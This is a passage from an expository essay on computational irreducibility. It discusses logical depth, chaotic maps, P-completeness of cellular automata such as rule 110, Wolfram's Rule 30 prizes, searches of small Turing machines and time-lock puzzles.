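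The first n cells of rule 30's center column may also be logically deep. A program of about log n bits can print them, but no known program that short does so quickly.

Depth is related to irreducibility, because if the rows of rule 30 are deep at a high enough significance level, rule 30 has no shortcut. A shortcut would be a fast, fixed program that takes only n as input. For most n, no program much shorter than log n bits can output row n, so the shortcut together with n would be close to the shortest program for that row. Since this program is also fast, the row would be shallow.

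The reverse does not hold, which is why Zwirn and Delahaye rejected depth as a definition of irreducibility. They first considered requiring each row to be deeper than the one before, but the depth of a row might occasionally drop. They then required a depth of order n² while allowing such drops. This fails for processes whose states are single bits, because either "print 0" or "print 1" produces the bit at once. Longer states have a similar problem, since each may have its own fast program even though no single fast program works for every n.

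For example, a process's nth state could be the binary digits of n followed by the nth cell of rule 30's center column. For most n, a program that contains this string and prints it is only a few bits longer than the shortest possible one, so the string is shallow. But finding the last digit from n alone may still take a lot of computation.

A process can also have deep states and be trivial to predict. Rule 204 leaves every cell unchanged, so if the starting row is deep, every later row is equally deep, and we can predict any of them by copying the first. Conversely, a long computation may produce a shallow state. Bennett describes a reversible cellular automaton whose pattern becomes deeper as it grows from a simple start. If the automaton has limited room and runs for long enough, its state becomes shallow again, because too little evidence of its history survives to distinguish the state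 from a random pattern.

Bennett also discusses Chaitin's omega, the probability that a universal computer halts if coin tosses choose its program. The first k binary digits of omega determine which programs of up to k bits halt. To find out which ones do, one can run all programs in parallel until those that have halted account for the probability given by these digits. Any program of up to k bits that is still running will never halt. This can take an extremely long time, but the digits are incompressible and therefore shallow. They make the computation possible but are not evidence that anyone has carried it out. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* (2026) points out that depth describes an end state, not the path that led to it.

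### Chaos as a loss of information

In a chaotic system, small differences between starting states grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. One of the simplest examples is the logistic map with parameter 4, which takes x to 4x(1 − x). Although this map is chaotic, Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann found a closed formula for it. If x is written as sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle. After n steps from a starting state x₀, the state is sin²(2ⁿθ₀), where θ₀ is the arcsine of √x₀.

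The formula also shows why the map is hard to predict. The value of sin² repeats every half turn, so we can measure the angle in half turns and write it in binary. Each step doubles the angle, which moves its digits one place to the left. If the starting angle is 0.01101..., the angle after two steps is 1.101..., and we can ignore the 1 in front because it stands for one half turn. The state after n steps depends only on the digits from place n + 1 onward, so we lose one bit of what we know about the starting angle at each step. If we know that angle to 20 bits, we can predict about 20 steps.

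Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, calculated how many steps the formula can reliably predict. If we know the angle to m decimal digits and want the answer to k digits, the limit is (m − k) log₂ 10 steps, or about 3.3 steps for each digit of difference. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so if one correct digit is enough, the limit is around 50 steps. Applying the map step by step is reliable for about as many steps. The formula cannot make up for missing information about the starting point. Conversely, as *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) observes of a similar map, anyone who can measure more than n bits of the starting point can predict n steps.

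Suppose we know the starting value exactly, say x₀ = 1/3, and want the first three digits of the state after n = 1,000,000 steps. *Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (2010) shows that the precision needed to apply the map repeatedly grows in proportion to the number of steps. We would have to start with about a million binary digits and do a million multiplications, most of them on very long numbers, which takes about n² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The formula needs π and one arcsine to about a million binary digits, which modern methods can compute in about n(log n)² operations. The formula is therefore much faster, but it cannot extend a forecast from an inexact measurement.

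If the starting angle is a fraction p/q of a half turn, the shortcut saves even more computation. The angle after n steps is then r/q of a half turn, where r is the remainder when 2ⁿp is divided by q. Repeated squaring finds r in a number of multiplications proportional to log n, at most a few dozen for the millionth step, and the numbers stay short because only remainders are kept. For these starting points, the logistic map is about as easy to predict as a planet's orbit, even though it is chaotic.

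Irreducibility does not require chaos either. A digital chip restores each voltage to the level for 0 or 1 at every step, so small disturbances die out instead of growing. The chip can still run rule 30, and if rule 30 has no shortcut, we cannot predict the result with much less work than the chip does. Moore's generalized shifts also tend to separate nearby starting points more slowly than a chaotic map does, because the mark moves back and forth instead of steadily in one direction. In one he simulated, the number of digits lost grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps that would be on the order of a hundred digits, compared with 10,000 for the horseshoe.

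*Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems* constructs a system that is both chaotic and capable of any computation. Chaos still differs from irreducibility, because better measurements of the starting state extend the forecast of a chaotic system but do little to reduce the work of predicting an irreducible one.

Irreducibility is a property of a process, relative to a particular question about it and a particular kind of machine. Undecidability, logical depth and chaos are properties of other kinds of things. The last column of the table assumes that rule 30 has no shortcut.

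| Notion | What it is a property of | Example without irreducibility | Irreducible example without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | A class of yes-or-no questions | A universal machine padded with idle steps | A program that fills in n rows of rule 30 and stops |
| High Kolmogorov complexity | A single string | A stored record of coin tosses | The first n cells of rule 30's center column |
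| Logical depth | A single string, at a chosen significance level | A deep row that rule 204 leaves unchanged | A single cell of rule 30's center column |
| Chaos | The effect of a rule on nearby starting states | The logistic map with parameter 4 | A digital chip running rule 30 |

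## What complexity theory proves about prediction

Wolfram argued that no machine can outrun every universal system, because it would have to outrun itself, but he ignored running times. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a version of this argument that counts steps. It uses the method of the time hierarchy theorem, first proved by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, which shows that a computer given enough extra time can solve problems that it could not solve before. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but not in n² steps.

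### A program that contradicts its predictor

The proof adds a time limit to the argument about the halting problem. Let D be a program that takes the text of a program P, n symbols long, and simulates P running on P's own text. D stops within about n³ steps. It answers "no" if P has answered "yes" by then, and "yes" otherwise.

Suppose some program Q gave the same answers as D in only n² steps. We could then run D on the text of Q. Simulating a program takes more steps than running it, by a constant factor times at most a logarithmic factor, so D might run out of time if the text is short. But we can lengthen the text of Q with comments that have no effect, until n³ steps are enough to simulate n² steps of Q. D then finishes the simulation and gives the opposite answer to Q, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works for any two running times that differ by more than the extra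 steps that simulation takes. The theorem that Zwirn and Delahaye cite, about n²(log n)² steps and n² steps, is one case.

A similar argument limits how fast any program can predict all others. Suppose A takes a program, an input and a number t, and returns the program's output after t steps, or "still running" if it hasn't finished. We can write a program E that takes the text of a program P and runs A to predict P's output on its own text after 2ⁿ steps. If A returns "yes", E outputs "no", and otherwise E outputs "yes". Suppose we run E on its own text. If A takes noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ steps, E finishes within 2ⁿ steps and contradicts A's prediction. To be correct, A must therefore take almost 2ⁿ steps on this input, less the few that E needs to prepare it.

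The bound loosens slightly if A runs on a better machine than the programs it predicts, because E then has to be rewritten for the weaker machine. This slows E by a constant factor if A's machine has a larger alphabet, or by a logarithmic factor if it has more tapes and the weaker machine has at least two. A general predictor might save at most that factor.

This proves the existence thesis, at least for running time and up to small factors, because no program can compute D's answers much faster than D does. However, D is designed only to give different answers from other programs, and another program may still compute D's answers quickly on nearly all inputs.

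### Why the way we write t matters

The question put to A contains a program of n symbols, a second copy of that text as the input, and the number 2ⁿ, which has n + 1 binary digits. For n = 1,000 the question fits on a page or two, but answering it takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Predicting a program t steps ahead therefore takes time exponential in the length of the question in the worst case, when t is given in binary. Theorists call the yes-or-no version, whether a program halts within t steps, the bounded halting problem. Unlike the halting problem, it is decidable, and the proof that it takes exponential time needs no unproved assumption.

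The same is true of some cellular automata. An automaton can carry out one step of a Turing machine at each update if each cell stores one symbol of the machine's tape and, if the head is there, the head's internal state. If the machine is universal and reasonably efficient, predicting a chosen cell after t updates takes a number of steps that is at least some fixed power of t in the worst case. So no method as fast as the digit comparison for rule 90, which takes about log t steps, can work for every starting pattern.

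If we write t as a row of t marks instead, the input is at least t symbols long, and simulation takes only polynomial time in that length. Moore and Nordahl state the problem this way in *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*. Simulation then counts as efficient, and the remaining question is whether many processors running in parallel could finish much sooner.

### Work that many processors can share

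P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in at most about (log n)ᵏ serial steps, where n is the size of the input and k is fixed for each problem. Serial steps must be done one after another because each needs the result of the one before. For example, one processor needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 numbers. With 512 processors, we can add the numbers in pairs, then keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds.

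A single processor simulating a d-dimensional automaton must fill in about tᵈ⁺¹ cells to predict one cell t steps ahead, as Moore notes in *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness*. A processor for every cell reduces this to about t rounds. Using fewer rounds requires some insight into the rule. For rule 90, we can add up the influences of the starting cells in pairs, so predicting it is in NC. Moore found that some automata with other algebraic structure also need only about log t or (log t)² rounds.

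A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. If any P-complete problem were in NC, P would equal NC. Few theorists expect this, and Moore and Nordahl write that it would be "almost as surprising to computer scientists as if P = NP."

The standard P-complete problem is the circuit value problem. We are given a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and its inputs, and must determine whether the output is true. One processor can do this easily by evaluating the gates in order. The problem is P-complete because we can turn any polynomial-time computation on a Turing machine into a circuit, with one layer of gates for each step. Each layer computes the contents of every tape cell from that cell and its neighbors in the previous layer. A fast parallel method would have to evaluate many layers at once or skip most of them, and nobody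 knows how to do this for circuits in general.

How hard an automaton is to predict also depends on the question we ask about it. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (Goles, Meunier and colleagues, 2009) compares three questions about one-dimensional automata. The first is to find the state of a cell, which takes at most about n² steps when the starting row has n cells. The second concerns cells arranged in a ring, where every pattern eventually enters a repeating cycle. Deciding whether that cycle is shorter than a given limit can be as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. The third is whether a local disturbance spreads without limit, which can be undecidable. P-completeness results usually concern the first question, or one close to it.

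### A circuit made of voting cells

One can show that predicting an automaton is P-complete by building circuits into its starting state. Moore did this for a rule in which each cell of a three-dimensional grid is either occupied or empty and adopts the majority state among itself and its six neighbors.

Moore's wires are long channels with a floor and two walls of occupied cells. The wall and floor cells have enough occupied neighbors to stay occupied. Each cell inside an empty channel has three occupied neighbors, one short of a majority. If we occupy one cell in the channel, the next one gains a fourth occupied neighbor and becomes occupied, then the one after it, and the signal travels along the wire. An occupied channel stands for "true" and an empty one for "false".

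Three wires meet at a gate. In an AND gate, the central cell starts with two occupied neighbors, so it needs signals from two wires before it becomes occupied and sends a signal along the third. The two signals can arrive at different times because occupied cells in this construction never empty again. In an OR gate, the central cell starts with three occupied neighbors, so one signal is enough. OR gates also let a wire branch, and wires can bend to run in any direction.

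Moore does not need a NOT gate. Since "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", and a similar rule holds for OR, we can push every negation back through the circuit until it applies only to an input. We then flip those inputs in the starting state. The whole circuit is now a pattern of occupied cells, and its output is true exactly when a certain cell becomes occupied. A method that could predict this cell in about (log t)ᵏ rounds could evaluate any circuit equally fast, and P would equal NC.

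The construction needs three dimensions so that wires can pass over each other. In one dimension the same rule is easy to predict, because any block of two or more equal cells stays fixed and alternating cells between blocks quickly disappear. Moore leaves the two-dimensional case open but notes that fast parallel methods exist for circuits with no crossing wires and no NOT gates.

### Rule 110 needed a faster proof

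Rule 110 has only one dimension, and the proof of its universality is less direct. Matthew Cook first translated a Turing machine into a tag system, which stores a string of symbols. At each step, it removes a fixed number of symbols from the front of the string and adds symbols to the back that depend only on the first symbol removed. Cook then translated the tag system into a simpler variant, and that variant into moving structures in rule 110.

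The first translation was extremely inefficient. As Cook explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009), a tag system can hardly detect which symbols are next to each other. The traditional method, from 1964, therefore treats the Turing machine's tape as a number and stores that many copies of a symbol. A tape with 40 binary digits can require more than a trillion copies, and the tag system must process all of them to simulate one step of the machine.

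Because of this slowdown, universality implied little about how hard rule 110 is to predict. Suppose simulating n steps of a Turing machine takes about 2ⁿ steps of rule 110. A method that predicted t steps of rule 110 in log t steps would then take about n steps to find the machine's result, which is no faster than running the machine directly. Universality therefore did not rule out even such an enormous shortcut. Aaronson's *Book Review on A New Kind of Science* (2002) pointed out that Wolfram's book did not discuss the slowdown, and that the slowdown blocked a natural argument from universality to the hardness of a related problem.

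Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, removed this obstacle by showing that rule 110 can simulate Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown. Predicting t steps of rule 110 is therefore P-complete. Neary (2008) explains that the improvement came in the intermediate stage of the simulation, the simpler variant of the tag system. The improvement also exponentially improved the known running times of some very small universal Turing machines that Cook had built to imitate rule 110.

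The faster simulation also implies a lower bound that does not depend on whether P equals NC. In Cook's construction, a particular string of 14 cells appears in the pattern if and only if the Turing machine halts. Deciding whether this string appears within t steps is therefore a form of the bounded halting problem. If t is written in binary and the starting row is described compactly, this takes time at least some fixed power of t in the worst case.

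Wolfram Science states that predicting any "standard" universal Turing machine or cellular automaton is P-complete, because any such system can emulate any other by a method in NC. The claim needs the qualifier "standard" because the padded machine from the previous section is universal but completes only about log t useful steps by step t, so predicting it is in NC. Proving P-completeness from universality requires an efficient simulation, and none was known for rule 110 until 2006. Wolfram Science also conjectures that predicting rule 30 is outside NC, but there is no known construction of gates or programs in rule 30 from which a similar proof could start.

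### Colliding particles and the exponent one half

Moore and Nordahl extended the method to lattice gases, which are cellular automata that imitate fluids with particles moving on a grid. In the simplest one, particles that collide head-on leave at right angles, and particles that meet at right angles pass through each other. A particle moving upward stands for "true", and its absence for "false". In the AND gate, each input particle collides head-on with a particle coming down and produces one moving sideways. If both inputs are present, the sideways particles meet and produce a particle moving upward. Delays, branching and negation can be built in the same way, so the gas can evaluate any circuit, and predicting it is P-complete.

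If P differs from NC, P-completeness rules out enormous savings, such as predicting a million steps in a few hundred rounds. It doesn't rule out smaller savings that would still be useful, such as a method that predicts t steps in t^0.9 rounds, or about 250,000 rounds for a million steps. Moore and Nordahl used a finer theory, Anne Condon's strict P-completeness. Condon studied square circuits, which have as many layers as gates in each layer, so n gates form √n layers. Evaluating one requires a number of serial steps roughly proportional to the number of layers, unless parallel processors can reduce the time for every problem in P from T steps to a smaller power of T.

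A lattice gas takes longer than this to evaluate the same circuit, because particles have to cross the circuit's width to meet at their gates. A square circuit has √n layers, each about √n gates wide, so the gas needs about √n steps per layer and n steps in all. In t steps it can therefore evaluate about √t layers. Under Condon's assumption, predicting t steps of the gas takes at least about t^(1/2) serial steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, or on the order of a thousand serial steps for a million steps of the gas. Moore and Nordahl conjecture that the true exponent is 1, which would mean that no number of processors could predict the gas much faster than simulating every step. Condon's proof does not seem to work for the narrower circuits needed to show this.

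The result is also limited to individual particles. Moore and Nordahl point out that heat flow is easy to predict, even though the heat equation describes the average behavior of a universal automaton made of colliding balls.

### Worst cases, open assumptions and smaller savings

Langton's ant shows that a worst-case result may be a poor guide to a particular run. The ant moves over a grid of black and white cells, turning one way on black and the other on white, and changes the color of each cell it visits. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (Maldonado, Gajardo and colleagues, 2017) proves that for a family of such ants, deciding whether the ant visits a given cell before a given time is P-complete. But on an all-white grid, Langton's ant wanders for about 10,000 steps and then repeats the same 104 moves forever, heading steadily away. From then on, its position can be found with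 a single division. The hard cases are grids whose starting colors encode a circuit. Predicting Rule 110 is also P-complete because of elaborate starting rows, so that result leaves open whether there is a shortcut for the pattern that grows from a single black cell.

P-completeness also depends on P being different from NC, which was still unproved in early December 2026, as far as published work shows. The better-known question of whether P equals NP was also open, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity. Answering that question would not automatically settle whether P equals NC. In November 2026, Anthropic proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, by this result, the permanent, a function of a matrix, has no polynomial-size circuits of additions and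 multiplications. This is a major lower bound, but it does not separate P from NC.

Even if P differs from NC, the P-completeness of predicting rule 110 doesn't rule out a program that finds row t in t^1.5 operations instead of about t², because many of those operations could still have to run one after another. Such a program would be a shortcut by the running-time definitions that Zwirn and Delahaye considered.

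Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that a computation of t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be carried out with only about √(t log t) cells of memory. A computation of a trillion steps, which might fill a trillion cells if run in the ordinary way, would need on the order of six million, ignoring constant factors. The method repeatedly recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, so it takes far longer than running the machine and is not a shortcut. The result still matters for definitions that require every program to pass through copies of the system's states, because a program using this method may never have room for a complete copy.

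Williams's theorem also implies a lower bound on time. Some problems need about n cells of memory, however long the computation takes. If a Turing machine could solve one of them in n^1.9 steps, the new method could solve it with only slightly more than n^0.95 cells, which is too few. These problems therefore need at least nearly n² steps, and the proof relies on no unproved assumptions.

### Lower bounds that people assumed

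For many problems, theorists have not proved a lower bound on the number of steps needed, but have assumed one because decades of work produced no faster method. Two of the most widely used assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Before then, researchers had improved on both methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

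*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows how to solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Both results use an algorithm, discovered by the AI model Claude, that multiplies two matrices but skips most of the work for entries of the product that aren't needed. Earlier researchers had shown how to translate both problems into a matrix problem of this kind, in order to argue that the matrix problem must be hard. Once it had a fast solution, the same translations gave faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths.

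P-complete problems are linked in the same way. An NC algorithm for Moore's voting cells would give one for rule 110, for lattice gases and for everything else in P. This makes such an algorithm less likely to exist, since people have tried to speed up many of these problems without finding one. But 3SUM and shortest paths also belonged to a large network of linked problems, and people still found faster algorithms for both.

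The savings are tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², and this comparison ignores enormous constant factors. Yet a saving this small would make rule 30 reducible under Zwirn and Delahaye's fourth definition. A long, unsuccessful search is decent evidence that rule 30 has no shortcut like rule 90's, but the 3SUM result suggests that it is poor evidence against a slightly smaller exponent. Anyone who claims that a process is irreducible should therefore say how large a saving the claim excludes.

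The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, had a similar history. Since the 1960s, the usual method has taken about n log n operations, which many people thought was the best possible. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that needs very slightly fewer, though Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, did not expect anyone to use it in practice soon. A larger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that testing whether a logical formula can be made true takes time exponential in the number of its variables. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. After that, his confidence that P differs from NP fell from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

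None of these results affects the time hierarchy theorem or the bound on general predictors, which are proved, or shows that any P-complete problem is in NC. Some of the same research produced lower bounds as well as faster methods. Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that in late November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform takes about n√(log n) operations and no fewer, and that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25. Both bounds apply to restricted kinds of computation, built from additions and multiplications, whereas proving that a cellular automaton has no shortcut would require ruling out every possible program.

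## Evidence that a particular process has no shortcut

Worst-case proofs do not settle whether one particular run of a cellular automaton has a shortcut. People have most closely studied the run of rule 30 that starts from a single black cell, and even simple statistical facts about rule 30 in general imply nothing about this run.

Suppose coin tosses decide the color of every starting cell. Rule 30 either copies the color of a cell's left neighbor or reverses it, depending on the other two cells. A cell's color after t steps depends on 2t + 1 starting cells, and changing the leftmost of these always changes the result. The possible starting rows therefore form pairs with opposite results, and exactly half of them make the cell black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* states this theorem for all rules that treat the left neighbor in this way. (Its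 own proof uses a lemma that is false as stated, but the pairing argument avoids it.)

Rule 90 also treats the left neighbor this way, so black and white are equally likely there too. But when rule 90 starts from a single black cell, its center column is white at every later step. That starting row is only one of 2²ᵗ⁺¹, and an average over all of them doesn't show what happens from that one.

Complexity theory is similarly hard to apply to single runs, because it measures how running time grows with the input, and a fixed starting state has no input to vary. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) set aside the usual complexity measures for this reason in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*. Zwirn and Delahaye avoid the problem by treating the step number n as the input.

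### The Rule 30 Prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about rule 30's center column. Problem 1 is whether the column always remains non-periodic, Problem 2 is whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and Problem 3 is whether finding the nth cell takes "at least O(n)" computational effort.

Only Problem 3 is directly about irreducibility. The Thue–Morse sequence shows why answering the other two would not be enough. Its nth term is 1 if n has an odd number of 1s in binary and 0 otherwise. The sequence never becomes periodic, and 0 and 1 occur equally often, but counting the 1s in n's binary form is enough to find the nth term. Wolfram gives a two-color automaton with this sequence as its center column. A yes to Problem 3 would, however, imply a yes to Problem 1, because if rule 30's center column became periodic, a short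 table and one division would give any later cell.

The wording of Problem 3 is slightly loose, because O(n) normally expresses an upper bound. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) interprets it as a lower bound proportional to n. Wolfram's formal version is slightly stronger and requires that no program's effort stay below a constant multiple of n, however large the constant. A program that always took 5n steps would refute the formal version but not the lower-bound version.

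Both versions leave a large gap between n steps and the roughly n² updates that running rule 30 directly takes. A program that found the nth cell in n^1.5 steps would be an excellent shortcut but would not settle Problem 3. Wolfram calls the choice of n "somewhat arbitrary". He knows of no method with an exponent below 2, though he does not doubt that some saving on n² is possible.

A program can already reduce the work modestly by using the stripes on the left of the pattern. The center cell at step n depends on a diamond of about n²/2 earlier cells. If the edge of the stripes keeps drifting left by a quarter of a cell per step, about 30% of that diamond lies inside the stripes, where the program could copy cells instead of computing them. The work would still grow in proportion to n².

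### What people have proved about the center column

Wolfram has computed the first billion cells of the column. They contain 50,076 more black cells than white ones, which is unremarkable, since a billion fair coin tosses typically give a difference of around 30,000. Every possible block of up to 22 cells occurs somewhere. He also ran many statistical tests and trained neural networks to predict the column, but found no regularity.

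I'd expect most easy shortcuts to leave some statistical trace, so these failures count for something.

A process can pass statistical tests for randomness and still have a shortcut. If a good cipher encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the results pass these tests, but anyone with the key can compute the millionth result without computing the earlier ones. A process that looks random for many steps may also become regular later. Wolfram found a four-color automaton whose center column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays one color for at least a million more.

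Proofs have made the most progress on Problem 1. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that at most one column of the pattern can become periodic. The argument that two adjacent columns can't both become periodic is short. In Rule 30, a cell's present color, its next color and its right neighbor's present color together determine its left neighbor's present color. If two adjacent columns repeated from some step onward, every column further left would repeat from that step with the same period. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than a full period after that step, so if it repeated, it would stay white forever. This is impossible because the growing pattern eventually reaches that column and turns a cell black.

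*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column can settle on a single color from any finite starting pattern. If a column stayed black, the column to its left would have to stay white, so the proof only has to rule out a column that stays white. Such a column would need black cells at every odd distance to its left beyond some point, which a finite pattern doesn't have. The next case, a column that ends up alternating between black and white, is still open.

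Other work excludes particular kinds of shortcut. A machine with two internal states can compute the nth term of the Thue–Morse sequence by reading the binary digits of n. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) proves that a machine of this kind for rule 30 needs at least 8,191 states if it reads the last digit first. This result does not limit programs whose memory can grow with n.

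*Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* examines the diagonals of the pattern. Given a suitable formula for one diagonal, a program can find the nth cell on it in about log n steps. But each cell of the center column lies on a different diagonal and needs its own formula, and the formulas grow quickly. One kind has 105 terms for the 20th diagonal and 64,939 for the 44th. The hard part is now finding the formula, and the paper gives no lower bound on the work needed to compute a center cell.

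A self-published text, *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026), announced a solution in March, but Condrey still treated Problem 1 as open in September. *Rule 30: One Black Cell* (2026), a project page from October, lists all three problems as open, and no accepted solution seems to have appeared by early December. Wolfram's list of things worth proving even includes a lower bound of log n, which is roughly the time it takes to read the digits of n.

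### Wolfram's search through small machines

It is hard to prove that no program is faster, but one can check every program up to a certain size. Wolfram did this in January 2026 with small Turing machines that use two symbols, 0 and 1. Each machine starts at the right-hand end of a number written in binary and stops when its head moves past that end. The digits left on the tape are the output. Wolfram recorded which function each machine computes and the longest time it takes on inputs of n digits.

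| States | Machines | Machines that always halt | Functions these compute | Functions or machines with no rival of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 2,017 | 189 | 105 |
| 3 | 2,985,984 | about 1,455,560 | about 18,400 | about 13,000 |

The last column counts cases in which no other machine of the same size computes the same function. For three states, a machine that differs only in the names of its states does not count as another machine. Wolfram calls the machines in this column isolates and describes their functions as irreducible with respect to machines of that size. From this he concludes that irreducibility is very common among small Turing machines.

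The top row of the table gives reason to doubt that conclusion. All eight one-state machines that always halt are isolates, yet Wolfram gives a formula for every function they compute. Each is the only one-state machine that computes its function because there are only 16 such machines. A machine can be an isolate because its class has few machines relative to the functions they compute, so being an isolate need not mean that its function is hard.

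The better evidence comes from isolates that are also slow. Machine 600720 has the longest running times Wolfram found among the three-state machines. Given the number 34, it runs for 315,391 steps and leaves 1,148 ones on the tape. Any machine of this kind would need about 2,300 steps just to reach the far end of the output and come back. Wolfram found formulas for some special inputs but none for the great majority. He then searched all 4,294,967,296 four-state machines and found 1,602 that compute the same function, none substantially faster.

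Machine 1342057 is also an isolate, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of digits in the input. Yet its function is very simple, because the difference between output and input depends only on the remainder when the input is divided by 16. No three-state machine computes this function faster, but the four-state machine 1517414255 computes it in at most seven steps, however long the input. In seven steps the head can visit only the four cells that hold the last four binary digits, and these digits determine the remainder.

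So a proof that no three-state machine is faster was almost no evidence of how hard the function is to compute. The result for machine 600720 is stronger because it held after one increase in machine size, but a machine with five or fifty states might still be faster. Wolfram expects that as machines get larger, more and more functions will have no significant speed-up. His search cannot establish this, and he describes the version of irreducibility it tests as restricted. He also notes that a large enough machine can store any finite set of answers.

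Fast machines can be rare even when they exist. Of the 2,220 four-state machines that compute the same function as machine 1342057, 1,583 have exactly its worst-case running time. An earlier comparison, *Program-size versus Time complexity* (Joosten, Soler-Toscano and Zenil, 2011), found that machines with more states usually compute a given function more slowly, and concluded that a machine picked at random would almost never be faster. *On the necessity of complexity* (Joosten, 2012) reported very few speed-ups, none more than linear. The earlier work only sampled the four-state machines and wrote inputs differently, so it could easily have missed a case like machine 1517414255.

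Wolfram's input convention also limits which functions his machines can compute. A machine leaves unchanged all the digits that its head never reaches. If its head has visited only the last m digits when it stops, adding 2ᵐ to the input therefore adds exactly 2ᵐ to the output. Joosten and colleagues call the general result the Strips Theorem. Wolfram reports that no machine with up to four states doubles its input, and the theorem implies that no larger machine can double every number under this convention either, because doubling would add 2ᵐ⁺¹ to the output. Doubling a binary number only requires writing a 0 at the end, so a function's absence from this class doesn't show that it is hard to compute.

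The counts are also somewhat uncertain. Wolfram assumed that a three-state machine always halts if it halted on all the inputs he tried, which went up to about two million. One machine halts on every input up to 150 but runs forever on 151.

### Trying to outguess the machines

Zenil and colleagues had tested whether a general-purpose program could predict the results of three-state machines, rather than looking for a faster machine. They ran each machine on the numbers 0 to 20, writing the number x as x + 1 ones, and stopped it after 1,000 steps. For 1,684 machines, they gave the results to a Mathematica function that searches for formulas behind number sequences, and used it to predict the missing values. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the machine's outputs, running times and use of tape.

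In a second round, Zenil and colleagues improved the predictor and ran the machines for up to two million steps, after which only eight machines, or 0.47%, remained unpredicted. These were the slowest, and one needed 894,481,409 steps. The researchers report that they found no shortcut for these eight.

They print eleven outputs from one of the eight, beginning 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111. The eleventh has 42 digits. But this sequence does have a pattern, which is easy to see in binary:

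| Output | In binary |
|---|---|
| 21 | 1010 1 |
| 43 | 1010 11 |
| 1367 | 10101010 111 |
| 2735 | 10101010 1111 |

Each output consists of repeated 10s followed by a block of 1s. The block of 1s grows by one each time, and the number of 10s doubles at every second output. All eleven printed values fit this pattern. If the pattern continues, the twenty-first output is 2,048 copies of 10 followed by 21 ones, and we can write it down without running the machine. The predictor received the numbers in decimal, and Zenil and colleagues warn that converting to decimal hid the structure of some other sequences.

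The two searches seem to give opposite answers about machines of the same size. Wolfram's test classifies thousands of three-state machines as irreducible, while the predictor failed on only eight. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Wolfram allows only competing machines of the same size, which makes shortcuts hard to find, while Zenil and colleagues allow any formula their software can discover from a few values. Failing to find a competing machine or guess a formula is far from proof that a process has no shortcut.

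### A shortcut that only some people have

Cryptographers sometimes want a computation that takes a long time. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until somebody has done a chosen number of steps. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large primes and publishes the product N and a number t. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder on division by N, and repeats this until they have done t squarings. The final number unlocks the message. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, calls such a computation intrinsically sequential, because the squarings are serial steps and extra processors do not help.

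With small primes we can follow both the slow method and the shortcut. If p is 7 and q is 11, N is 77. The successive results are 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on. Squaring t times raises 2 to the power 2ᵗ. By Euler's theorem, 2 raised to the power (p − 1)(q − 1), here 60, leaves remainder 1 on division by 77. We can therefore replace the exponent 2ᵗ by its remainder on division by 60. For t = 1,000, we can find this remainder, 16, in about ten steps by repeated squaring. The thousandth squaring therefore gives the remainder of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, on division by 77, which is 9.

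Anyone who knows p and q can do the same for a large puzzle. Nobody knows how to find (p − 1)(q − 1) without them, because for this kind of N, doing so is as hard as finding the factors.

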